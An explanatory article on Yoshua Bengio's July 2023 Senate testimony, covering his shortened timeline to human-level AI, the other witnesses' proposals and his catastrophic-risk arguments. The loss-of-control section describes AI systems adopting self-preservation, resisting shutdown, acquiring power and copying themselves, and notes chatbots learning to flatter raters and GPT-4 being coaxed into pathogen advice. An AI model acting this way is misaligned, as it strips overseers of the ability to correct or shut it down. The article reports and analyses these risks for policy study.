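# Yoshua Bengio's July 2023 Senate testimony on how soon human-level AI could arrive

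## The hearing of July 25, 2023 and its three witnesses

On July 25, 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that AI able to match people at most mental tasks might arrive within a few years to a couple of decades. He had once thought it was decades or even a century away. He warned that governments might not be ready in time, and asked them for regulation, international agreement and research. Two other witnesses testified with him: Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley.

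Bengio helped to found deep learning, the method behind almost all current AI, in which a network of simple computing units adjusts itself to fit huge numbers of examples. He began working on these networks as a graduate student in the 1980s, finished a doctorate at McGill University in 1991 and joined the Université de Montréal in 1993. He later founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) ends with a biography that describes him as the most cited computer scientist in the world as of 2022. He says that before then he had worked to publicise the dangers of discrimination, AI-enabled weapons and the concentration of power.

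ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed Bengio's mind about the pace of the field, though not at once. TIME's profile *Yoshua Bengio* says he had a "visceral" first reaction, then spent the winter and most of the spring adjusting to it. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote that he asked himself whether his work, which aimed to close the gap between machines and human intelligence, still fit his values.

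OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. The same month, Bengio and Russell signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The letter asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they carried on. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* notes that all three July witnesses had signed the statement.

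On July 21, 2023, four days before the hearing, President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted voluntary commitments. The law firm WilmerHale counted eight of them in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The companies promised security tests, watermarks on AI-generated sound and images, and public reports on what their systems could and could not do, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). They also agreed to guard their model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who obtains them run a trained system. Nobody could enforce these commitments, and Russell noted that where the text listed unacceptable behaviour by AI systems, the companies undertook only to "give significant attention" to it.

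### What the two senators wanted

The hearing, "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation", was one of a series that the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held that year. On May 16 the subcommittee had heard Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whose testimony appears in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, had opened that session with a recording of his cloned voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Opening the July hearing, he said he wanted to move from general principles to specific recommendations and "to use this hearing to write real laws", according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

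He proposed licences for companies doing high-risk AI development, testing and audits by outsiders, legal limits on uses connected with elections and nuclear weapons, and disclosure when AI is in use. He had also decided that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency, which would write rules and fund research into countermeasures against runaway systems. He considered the White House commitments a good start but "unspecific and unenforceable". He did not expect the pause that the open letter had asked for, and he compared the state of the industry to a gold rush.

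Josh Hawley of Missouri, the ranking member (the senior senator of the minority party), cared more about who would own the technology. He named his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and described his nightmare as a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. He and Blumenthal had already introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would let Americans sue AI companies by denying those companies the legal shield that protects social media platforms. His questions reflected these concerns. He asked Amodei about a press report that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10 percent, and Amodei accepted it as broadly correct. He asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply of chips. He also read out the average hourly wages of the Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and abusive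 text for ChatGPT, which were between $1.46 and $3.74.

Much of the session, which lasted a little over two hours, dealt with deepfakes, election disinformation, privacy and musicians' royalties rather than Bengio's forecast. Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) had previewed it as an appearance by Amodei "and two professors", one of whom was Bengio.

### The terms

Bengio's written testimony defines human-level AI as AI "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks". Others call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but Russell reserved that name for machines that equal or exceed people "in every relevant dimension", a much harder standard to meet. This difference matters when comparing the witnesses' timelines. Bengio defines superhuman AI as systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. He expected it to follow human-level AI, because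 digital computers can copy their programs and pool what they learn in ways that brains cannot.

Misalignment is a gap between what people intend an AI system to do and the goals it pursues. Bengio explained it to the senators by comparing it to contracts. No one can write a contract that foresees every circumstance, so a party who wishes to can follow the wording while defeating the purpose. Misuse occurs when someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm, and the system may work exactly as that person intends. Bengio used "loss of control" to mean a situation in which people can no longer correct or switch off a system that acts against their interests. He called a powerful system that pursues harmful goals a "rogue AI", whether or not anyone had meant it to pursue them.

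### Amodei: test the machines before release

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, began with the speed of AI progress. He measured the power of an AI system as roughly the product of three quantities: the number of chips used in training, which was growing two- to fivefold a year; the speed of each chip, which was doubling every one to two years; and the efficiency of the algorithms, which was doubling yearly. Multiplied together, these rates give about a six- to twentyfold increase in power each year. He advised writing policy for the technology that would exist in two or three years.

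Amodei divided the risks into short, medium and long term. In the short term he listed bias, privacy, copyright and misinformation, all problems with existing systems. He wanted the senators to focus on the medium term, two to three years out, mainly because he feared AI would by then help many more people make biological weapons. The long-term risks came from autonomous systems that people might fail to control, which at the extreme could threaten humanity as a whole. He thought these dangers "at least potentially real" but too abstract to legislate for directly, and he suggested that work on the nearer risks would serve as practice.

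He made three related recommendations. The United States should secure the AI supply chain, including chipmaking equipment, chips, and the trained models stored on company servers, which thieves could copy. Congress should require new models to pass safety tests at regular checkpoints during training and again before release, starting with tests for national security risks. Because the science of testing was still at an early stage, the government should fund it through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a proposed shared research facility, the National AI Research Resource. He argued that a secure supply chain would let America impose strict rules on its own companies without losing its lead, and that better measurement would keep those rules from becoming a rubber stamp.

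Although he headed an AI company, Amodei wrote that, given how hard AI systems were to control, strict standards might slow development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He left the sentence out of his spoken remarks.

### Russell: withdraw the machines that misbehave

Russell had spent a decade studying how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves. Developers usually build AI by giving a machine an objective and letting it find the means. Russell called the problem of giving it the wrong objective the King Midas problem, after the king who was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. His example was social media, where companies told their algorithms to maximise clicks and the algorithms, he said, learned to do it by manipulating users and polarising societies. He was more careful in his written testimony, where he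 based the claim on theory and simulation and said that the platforms' secrecy had prevented large experiments. Large language models such as ChatGPT worried him more, because they learn by imitating human writing and may pick up human goals, and nobody knows how to find out which ones.

His proposals were blunter than Amodei's. He wanted:

- a new federal agency with the power to make rules, because the field changes too fast for Congress to keep up by passing bills
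- an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine
- a kill switch in every system, which the provider must use if the system copies itself or breaks into other computers
- forced removal from the market of any system that breaks the rules, for offences ranging from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons
- a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill human beings

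Russell considered the recall the most important item, and he defended it on economic grounds. By his figures, investors were putting about $10 billion a month into AGI start-ups, some ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, so no agency could match the developers' resources. But if a recall could put a company out of business, he argued, the company would spend its own money on understanding its systems. He told the senators that it was "no excuse" for developers to say they could not prevent the forbidden behaviour.

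### Where the witnesses agreed

Blumenthal observed that airlines must report accidents to the authorities while AI companies had no duty to report anything, and he asked whether the witnesses would favour such a requirement. All three nodded, and Bengio added "Absolutely". Amodei saw no trade-off between safety and innovation here, though he saw real ones elsewhere. Russell thought a recall was unworkable without reports, since someone has to learn of the failure first.

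They also agreed, to different degrees, that companies should be wary of publishing the weights of powerful models. Bengio, who described himself as a lifelong advocate of open source, went furthest. He had already urged the government to stop further releases of large pretrained models, because a bad actor could adapt one to a harmful task for a tiny fraction of what it had cost to train. Amodei thought the models released so far carried fairly limited risk, and he did not object to releasing small and medium ones. He was concerned about the direction of releases, because a company that has given away a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, cut off a user or change the model. Russell discussed liability, and compared the publisher of a dangerous model to a firm that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets with a warning label.

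This agreement means a little less than it appears to, because every witness had signed the extinction statement and none spoke for developers who publish their models' weights. Nobody filled that gap even though Blumenthal criticised Meta by name for how it had released its LLaMA models. The senators heard the case for openness only as a concession from people who wanted to restrict it.

Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately, and their answers differed. Russell chose the agency and the removal of offending systems. Bengio endorsed both and added spending on safety equal to what the world spends on making AI more capable. Amodei chose testing and audits, run by either a new agency or an existing one, as long as it happened fast.

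The witnesses disagreed more deeply over whether current safety methods were any good. Amodei presented constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model to follow written principles, as imperfect but improving. Russell included it among methods he called "highly porous" and said that, if they were nuclear reactors, they would leak continuously and explode frequently. He preferred designs with mathematical guarantees, though such designs hardly existed. The witnesses also differed on international policy. Amodei wanted to protect an American lead. Russell, who had visited China the month before, thought people had slightly overstated the threat from its laboratories. Bengio wanted the United States to agree on safety rules with China and to work on defences with its allies.

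### The versions of Bengio's testimony

Bengio's testimony exists in several forms, which people quote interchangeably. The oral statement he read is a little over 600 words long. It gives the least precise timeline for human-level AI, "within a few years or decades," compared with a couple of decades in the written text. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript also includes his answers to questions, which covered points he had not written down, including a rough estimate of how much regulation could reduce the chance of a rogue AI.

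Bengio's written testimony fills 14 pages of the printed record and is the fullest account of his views at the time. Twenty people commented on it before he submitted it. It is the only one of the three texts he prepared for July 2023 in which he works through the ways AI could cause major harm and lists many specific regulations. In later comments to a federal advisory committee on AI, he referred its members to this testimony for details.

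On the day of the hearing, Bengio also published a condensed version of his testimony for the public as a blog post, *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*. It keeps the forecast, the four factors through which he thought governments could reduce the danger (access, misalignment, raw intellectual power and scope of actions) and the three main requests. It leaves out the harm scenarios and does not mention licences, which he asked for both aloud and in the written text.

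The last version is Bengio's essay *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in 2024 in a special issue of the Harvard Data Science Review. In the abstract, he describes it as a revised transcription of his testimony. He also stresses there the need for democratic control of powerful AI, whether companies or governments hold it, a concern he raises more briefly in the 2023 texts. Because he revised the essay after the hearing, the 2023 texts are better evidence of what he told the Senate.

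## The forecast: from decades or a century to a few years or a couple of decades

Bengio stated his forecast several times in the summer of 2023, in slightly different terms. He first gave numbers a month before the hearing, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* on his website, where his 95% confidence interval for the arrival of superhuman intelligence was 5 to 20 years. He wrote that his range had been 20 to 100 years before ChatGPT and GPT-4. In August, in the essay about his change of mind, he gave the same 5 to 20 years for human-level AI, with 90% confidence. He did not give the senators either percentage.

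| Text | What arrives | When | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ, June 2023 | superhuman AI | 5 to 20 years | 95% |
| Written testimony, July 2023 | human-level AI | "a few years to a couple of decades" | "plausible" |
| Written testimony, later passage | superhuman AI | "just a few years away" | "a significant probability" |
| Oral statement, July 2023 | human-level AI | "a few years or decades" | "could be" |
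| Essay, August 2023 | human-level AI | 5 to 20 years | 90% |

Bengio also described his earlier estimate in two ways, as "a few decades and a century" in the body of the written testimony and as "decades or even centuries" in its summary and in what he read aloud.

The percentages are also odd. Bengio expected superhuman AI to come after human-level AI, yet he gave both the same range and was more confident about superhuman AI (95%) than human-level AI (90%). He probably pictured the two as almost a single event, since his definition of human-level AI already includes systems stronger than people at most cognitive tasks, and he thought the step from there to superhuman AI would be short. Still, the difference between 90% and 95% is too small to support a strong conclusion.

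### Blumenthal's "couple of years"

Blumenthal opened his second round of questions by saying he thought the witnesses all agreed that superhuman AI was not decades away but "perhaps just a couple of years away". None of them had said that. Amodei had come closest with his two-to-three-year warning about biological weapons, but that was a forecast about misuse, which does not require a superhuman system. Blumenthal had mentioned a two-year timeline for biological dangers in his opening remarks, and he seems to have applied it to superhuman AI.

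Amodei answered first. He repeated his estimate of two to three years for biological risks and put the risks from "truly autonomous" models further off, though perhaps not by much. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Bengio then began with "I completely agree" but added that there was a lot of uncertainty about the timeline. He said it could be a few years or a couple of decades, because "research is impossible to predict", but that the trend was very concerning. The correction was gentle, and Blumenthal did not return to the point. Russell, who spoke last, offered no date.

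### Why Bengio changed his mind

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures. It sometimes gave incoherent answers, which suggested to him that it was still far from having system 2 abilities, the deliberate reasoning and planning that psychologists contrast with fast intuition (system 1). Within a month or two he had grown more impressed. The program handled language so well that he thought it was essentially passing the Turing test, the milestone Alan Turing proposed in 1950, at which a person chatting by text can hardly tell a machine from a human. Most of the time, it could also appear to reason. Bengio told the senators that he did not consider this human-level AI, but he was shaken because he had not seen it coming and the field had beaten expectations many times in the previous decade.

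GPT-4 was visibly better at system 2 tasks. OpenAI had not published its design, but Bengio thought the gain probably came from more computing power and from longer training or better data, rather than from a fundamental change in the design. If scale alone could do so much, he reasoned, minor changes to the algorithms might close the rest of the gap in a few years.

In the FAQ, Bengio raised researchers' standard objection to this kind of reasoning, that one climbs towards what looks like the summit and finds another mountain behind it. He conceded the point but replied that his concern did not depend on scaling being enough. Companies were spending billions of dollars, people were working on every one of the open problems, and no one could know whether a hidden obstacle remained. This is a good reason not to rule out early arrival, but a poor one for being 90% sure of arrival within 20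 years, because a hidden obstacle would delay it, possibly by a long time.

Bengio's own research gave him a further reason to shorten his forecast. He reported in his written testimony that Hinton believed the necessary ingredients were probably known already, while he and LeCun thought that researchers had worked out intuition but were still missing parts of reasoning. For more than two years, Bengio had been working on a new way of training large neural networks that might supply those parts. In the FAQ he described the general approach as training existing generative models with additional machinery and objectives so that they reason better, stay coherent and can imagine plans and alternatives. This work led him to think that the field could be close to a breakthrough. Outsiders could do little to check the claim in 2023, and although Bengio knew the problem very well, he was judging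 the prospects of his own unfinished method.

### From human-level to superhuman

The argument about digital hardware concerns what happens after machines reach human level. Bengio took it from a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023. A person's knowledge is stored in the connections of a single brain and is lost when that person dies. A trained neural network is a list of numbers, so anyone with enough computers can run thousands of identical copies. Each copy can learn from different material, and the copies can then pool the changes to their numbers so that every copy gains what the others learned. In a BBC interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

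People have to share knowledge by talking, and Bengio said speech can carry 39 bits per second. A network with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits. Reading them aloud at that rate would take about 13,000 years, but a data centre can copy them in minutes. Bengio's own example was ChatGPT, which was trained in a few months on so much of the internet's text that a person reading every day would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to read it all.

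Bengio concluded that a machine built on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically surpass humans, since it would also have the advantages of computer hardware. This seems sound for speed and breadth of learning, but it doesn't help predict when machines will reach human level. ChatGPT already had all these advantages in 2023 and still fell short, so hardware amplifies the abilities a system has but doesn't supply missing ones. The argument does imply a shorter gap between human-level and superhuman AI, which may be why Bengio gave the same dates for both.

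Bengio answered doubts that human-level AI is possible by saying that scientists agree brains are biological machines, and that nobody has found a reason people could not build something at least as intelligent.

### Why the five-year case mattered most

Bengio singled out the short end of his range, telling the senators that if human-level AI came within five years, scientists, regulators and international organisations would most likely not be ready, because they would need significantly longer to reduce the threats. Other witnesses gave examples of how slowly institutions move. Amodei said that moving chip production to the United States would take five to seven years, longer than he expected some of the dangerous applications to take. Russell described three years of negotiation with a social media platform over access to its data, after which the platform backed out.

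This argument for preparing early holds even if human-level AI is unlikely to arrive within five years. Governments that prepare before they need to will have spent some money and effort too soon, but if AI arrives before they are ready, they may have no chance to repair the damage. In his August essay, Bengio retold a 1939 discussion between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio sided with Szilard on how to make decisions, but agreed that scientists should not assert what they cannot support.

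Bengio wrote that he used to think nobody could write safety rules for a machine that did not exist, just as nobody could have regulated airliners before the Wright brothers flew. He argued instead that AI had passed the Wright brothers' stage, with over 100 million people using ChatGPT, and that measures such as licensing, audits and reporting do not depend on knowing a machine's final form. He admitted that the lack of clear harm scenarios still made regulation difficult.

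### A judgement, and what its numbers imply

Bengio explained why the old range had come to seem wrong and then stated a new one without calculating it. He was open about this, writing in August that no mathematical model could settle how research, technology and politics would develop over the next decade.

Bengio's 90% interval leaves a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives outside it. If he thought arrival before the interval as likely as arrival after it, that implies about a 5% chance of human-level AI before mid-2028. On the same assumption, his 95% interval for superhuman AI implies a 2.5% chance. Yet he told the Senate in his written testimony that there was "a significant probability that superhuman AI is just a few years away", which most readers would take to mean a chance well above 2.5%.

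Two readings would bring the statements closer together. "A few years" might mean as many as seven or eight. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for a delay that could be very long but can't be negative, Bengio's 90% interval has its midpoint at ten years, in mid-2033, and gives about a 20% chance of arrival within seven years and 30% within eight. But this reading fits poorly with his explanation to the senators that the short timeframe was "say within 5 years". Alternatively, "significant" might mean large enough to act on, as Szilard thought 10% was. That fits Bengio's reasoning better, though a senator could not have inferred it from the sentence.

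Bengio's earlier range is a further reason for caution. It ran from 20 to 100 years and the new one runs from 5 to 20, so they overlap only at 20. He did not say how confident he had been in the old range. But the new range is narrower, even though a forecaster who has had to replace his entire range after a few months of surprises has reason to make the next one wide.

### Hinton, LeCun and the wider field

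Bengio wrote that Hinton and LeCun now shared this estimate. When he read his statement aloud, he didn't name them and referred only to "many top AI researchers, including myself".

The claim is roughly right for Hinton. He had long thought that human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away, but he told NPR that it was now "maybe only five", according to the Fox News reporter Julia Musto. In an interview carried by Technology Times, he expected the critical moment in five to 20 years, the same range as Bengio's, but would not rule out "a year or two" or 100 years. He was much less sure than Bengio, whose interval implies a probability of about 95% for human-level AI within 20 years. In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in early 2024, Hinton put the probability that AI would become smarter than people within 20 years at 50%, according to Analytics India Magazine.

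The claim does not fit LeCun's views well. In June 2023 he told the BBC that AI would surpass human intelligence, but that this would take years, if not decades (Digital Trends), because researchers were still missing essential concepts (21st Century Chronicle). Earlier that year, in a discussion with Andrew Ng about the proposed pause, he had said that chatbots perhaps gave people the impression that human-level intelligence was closer (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*). In December he wrote that it was "clearly not in the next 5 years" (DailyAI, *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent*, 2023). LeCun could have accepted "a couple of decades", but he rejected "a few years", the part of the range on which Bengio based his case for urgency. Bengio's own percentages also make arrival within five years very unlikely, so the two men's estimates were closer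 than they sounded.

Bengio had spoken of "many" leading researchers, and a survey by the research group AI Impacts soon gave a broader picture. In the autumn of 2023, after the hearing, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group's survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060, so the field had moved in Bengio's direction. His forecast still differed from the survey's in leaving less room for both early and late arrival. The respondents gave early arrival more weight than his interval did, even though their target was harder to reach, and their 50% date fell after his range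 had ended.

The survey also shows how much such estimates depend on how the question is framed. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which sounds much like the same question, the 50% date moved to 2116.

### The forecast in December 2026

Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years, counted from the summer of 2023, runs from mid-2028 to mid-2043. That window has not opened, so nobody can yet say whether the forecast is right, but his reasons are easier to check.

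Later events have supported his hunch about reasoning. In September 2024, fourteen months after the hearing, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. The company had trained it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded for success. o1 was still a large language model, and the change was closer to the modest adjustment Bengio had thought might be enough than to overcoming another major obstacle, although it was not the method he had been developing.

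AI has since improved quickly even on tests designed to be hard for it. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small game-like worlds where it must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the worlds and the best AI systems scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*). Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup.

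AI has progressed even further in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been solved from 1992 to 2025. It is hard to say that machines that do this lack system 2 abilities. But a proof is far easier to check than a business plan, so success in mathematics may not carry over to business planning.

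Whether all this already amounts to human-level AI depends on the definition, and Bengio did not specify which humans a machine must match or how to count the tasks. A generous reader could argue that the best systems of December 2026 qualify, in which case his forecast was too slow and the event fell in the early 5%. Someone who requires a machine to take over most office jobs from start to finish would say that the question is still open.

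People who follow the field closely disagree about how much time is left. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Both dates fall within Bengio's window, though both are for something more demanding than human-level AI as he defined it. Erdil also saw about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029. That is several times the chance Bengio's interval allowed for human-level AI by about the same date, though Erdil had three more years of evidence.

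The other two laureates disagree. Hinton has since told CBS that human-level AI could arrive in ten years or less, Fortune reported. In May 2026, LeCun was still warning people against making life-altering decisions based on exaggerated claims about AI's future, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

Bengio has become less interested in naming a date. His most recent dated estimate comes from a January 2026 video interview, which Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years* (2026) summarised as a spectrum, from AI that performs most human tasks within five years to slower progress if the technology runs into unseen limits. The wording is the magazine's and includes no probability, but the fast end would mean about January 2031, well inside the 2023 range. A month later, while presenting the International AI Safety Report in India, he called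 the idea of AI reaching human level "meaningless", according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). He expected future systems to be extremely weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands. On this view, AI will not reach human level on a single day, so forecasting a date is much less useful. He still worries about lead time, and said in September 2026 that "society needs time", according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

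Newspapers have also linked Bengio to a ten-year figure, but this is a period in which he thinks a catastrophe is possible, not a new forecast for human-level AI. In May 2026, the headline of *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the risk of extinction "within 10 years". As The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* explained, the warning came from an interview Bengio gave the Wall Street Journal in October 2025, so the ten years run to about 2035.

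## How the testimony says advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm

In his written testimony, Bengio distinguished an AI system's goals and values from its ability to achieve them. He told the senators that researchers can make progress on either one separately. If so, a very capable system need not have good goals. Someone can give it a bad goal, or it can acquire one that nobody chose.

Giving a system a bad goal took little skill in 2023. A user could ask a chatbot for disinformation as easily as for a summary of a report. Bengio noted that people without expertise had already used prompts to get advice from GPT-4 on designing pandemic-grade pathogens and finding security holes. Others had built AutoGPT, a program that turns a chatbot into a system that acts on the internet without a person approving each step. Amodei told the hearing that such programs were not particularly effective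 yet but might be "a taste of the future", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

Bengio's June 2023 FAQ answers the objection that goals and intelligence are not so easily separated, and that a system with basic instructions not to harm people would follow them. He granted that most people cannot simply drop their compassion, but said that some ignore theirs and nearly everyone takes on new goals at work. AI researchers routinely change a machine's goal, and can make winning at Go its only one. The Go example is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot learns its knowledge and its habits from the same text, and these may be harder to separate than a game-playing program and its score. But the coaxing of GPT-4 is good evidence for the more modest claim that the values developers train into a system do not reliably restrain it.

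### The letter and the spirit of a contract

People with good intentions can also end up with a harmful machine. Bengio compares the developer to a company A that hires company B, the machine, to deliver some result. B can do exactly what the contract requires and still not give A what it wanted. Economists have studied this problem at length, and Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics for their work on contracts.

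On Bengio's account, B may understand perfectly well what A meant, but that understanding gives it no reason to do what A wants. The problem therefore would not disappear once machines are clever enough to grasp what we want, though many people expect it to.

Bengio thought misalignment was already causing harm, as when a chatbot insults a user or a vision system recognises Black people's faces much less well than others. The second can happen if developers reward a system for its average accuracy. This leaves a loophole, because the system can do badly on a group that appears in few of its training photographs and still score well.

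The comparison explains how loopholes arise better than why a machine would exploit them. Company B had its own interests before it signed anything, while an AI system's goals come from its training and instructions. Bengio's FAQ partly explains why an AI system might exploit loopholes. Developers reward something they can measure in place of what they really want, and the harder a system pursues the measure, the more the two diverge. Economists call this Goodhart's law. For example, companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, which teaches the chatbots to please and convince the raters, not necessarily to tell them the truth.

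Bengio argued that people can usually restrain one another because their abilities are comparable and many weak people can combine against a strong one. Companies that exploit contracts also face courts and the loss of future business. Bengio feared that people could not restrain a much more intelligent machine, so a slight misalignment could do great damage.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

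Bengio described three scenarios. The first is deliberate misuse. An AI that learns molecular biology to design medicines can also design a weapon, and one that writes software can write a computer virus that defeats existing defences. People could do these things before AI, but AI does part of the work, so many more people could try. In his most extreme case, an autonomous system orders DNA online from biotechnology companies and hires people to assemble a lethal pathogen, perhaps without their knowing it.

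In the second scenario, a tool does harm that nobody intended. For example, a bank's algorithm may discriminate against people of colour because its training data were biased or its designers did not think about the problem. Bengio put a possible nuclear disaster in the same category. Human operators tend to follow a computer's recommendations even when it is fallible, so a subtly misaligned system could have grave consequences during a nuclear alert.

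The third scenario is loss of control, which Bengio thought could emerge "in as little as a few years". A system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, so one that plans well enough may adopt staying on as a subgoal, even though nobody told it to survive. That would put it in conflict with anyone who tries to turn it off, and Bengio mentioned the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer turns on its crew. A developer could also deliberately give a system a survival goal. In the FAQ, he added that the same reasoning favours acquiring power and knowledge, since both help with almost any goal.

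Bengio argued that it might be too late to correct an AI system's goal after the first sign of trouble. He said people tend to close loopholes only after someone has exploited them, and with a superhuman system a single exploit might do irreparable damage. He also did not think people could count on being able to shut such a system down. The FAQ cites Oliver Sourbut's list of reasons: a system might gain power too quickly or too quietly for anyone to react, it might have copies elsewhere, and people who had come to depend on it might resist turning it off.

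This reasoning shows that staying on would be useful for most goals, but not that a given system will try to stay on. The system would also have to foresee its shutdown, and its goal would have to outweigh any instruction to accept being shut down. Bengio was quite confident that one kind of superhuman AI could be safe, an "oracle" that answers questions and has no goals or plans. But he conceded that anyone could turn an oracle into an agent by putting it inside a program like AutoGPT. So a safe design would not be enough unless society could also stop people from misusing it.

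### The four factors

Bengio called his four factors choke points, because each is a condition for major harm that governments could act on. The first is access, meaning who can use a powerful system and under what rules. He pointed out that few people may fly a passenger jet or hold a national security clearance, and only after someone has checked their skill and trustworthiness. AI companies now restrict access to some of their products in a similar way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

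The second factor is misalignment. Bengio described a well-aligned system as one that does what its operators intend and also respects "our values and norms". These aims conflict when the operator is a terrorist, so better alignment with the operator's intentions would make deliberate misuse easier. Bengio wanted independent audits to test how well a system's goals matched society's values, and a ban on powerful systems that were not convincingly safe.

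The third factor is raw intellectual power, meaning a system's ability to understand the world and make plans. It depends on algorithms, computing power and data, and Bengio suggested monitoring all three and possibly restricting them. The last factor is scope of actions, which covers what a system can affect and how well society can limit the damage. He said an AI controlling powerful weapons, for example, can do much more harm than one controlling a building's heating and air conditioning.

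A catastrophe generally requires all four factors, so weakening any one of them lowers the risk. For example, a highly intelligent and badly misaligned system can do little harm if the heating really is all it can control. But the factors are not independent, since a sufficiently intelligent system might widen its own scope by breaking into other computers or persuading its operators to help. Bengio also raised the concern that limiting access could leave a few large companies with too much power.

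### The formula

In the FAQ, Bengio invited readers to break the risk of catastrophe into four probabilities and estimate each, assuming no relevant changes in society or its regulations.

- PA is the probability that, within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- PB is the probability, if A happens, that someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
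- PC is the probability, if A happens, that someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
- PD is the probability that existing defences will prevent a catastrophe if A happens and then B or C does.

The approximate risk is then:

P = PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The product (1 − PB)(1 − PC) is the chance that neither B nor C happens, if the two are independent. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one happens. The last term is the chance that the defences fail.

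Bengio did not publish his own values for the four probabilities in the FAQ, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose PA is 0.5, PB is 0.8, PC is 0.5 and PD is 0.9. The chance of B or C is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 4.5%. Halving PB to 0.4 lowers the risk only to 3.5%, because someone may still cause a disaster by mistake. If PB stays at 0.8 and PD falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the risk doubles to 9%. With numbers like these, the risk depends far more on how well the defences work than on how many people wish to do harm.

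Bengio also wrote that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability "by almost as much". This is true only if each user is very unlikely to cause a disaster. Suppose a million people have access and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing one. The chance of at least one disaster is 63%. With a thousand users it is 0.1%, about 630 times lower. But if each user's chance is one in ten thousand, a disaster is practically certain with a million users and still has a 9.5% chance with a thousand, so the same restriction cuts the risk only about tenfold.

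Even so, the tenfold cut reduces the risk more in absolute terms, by about 90 percentage points compared with 63. The calculation also treats the thousand remaining users as a random sample of the million, but they would not be. Licensing should keep out many of the most dangerous people, which would make the restriction more effective than the calculation implies, although it would be less effective if someone stole a copy of the model.

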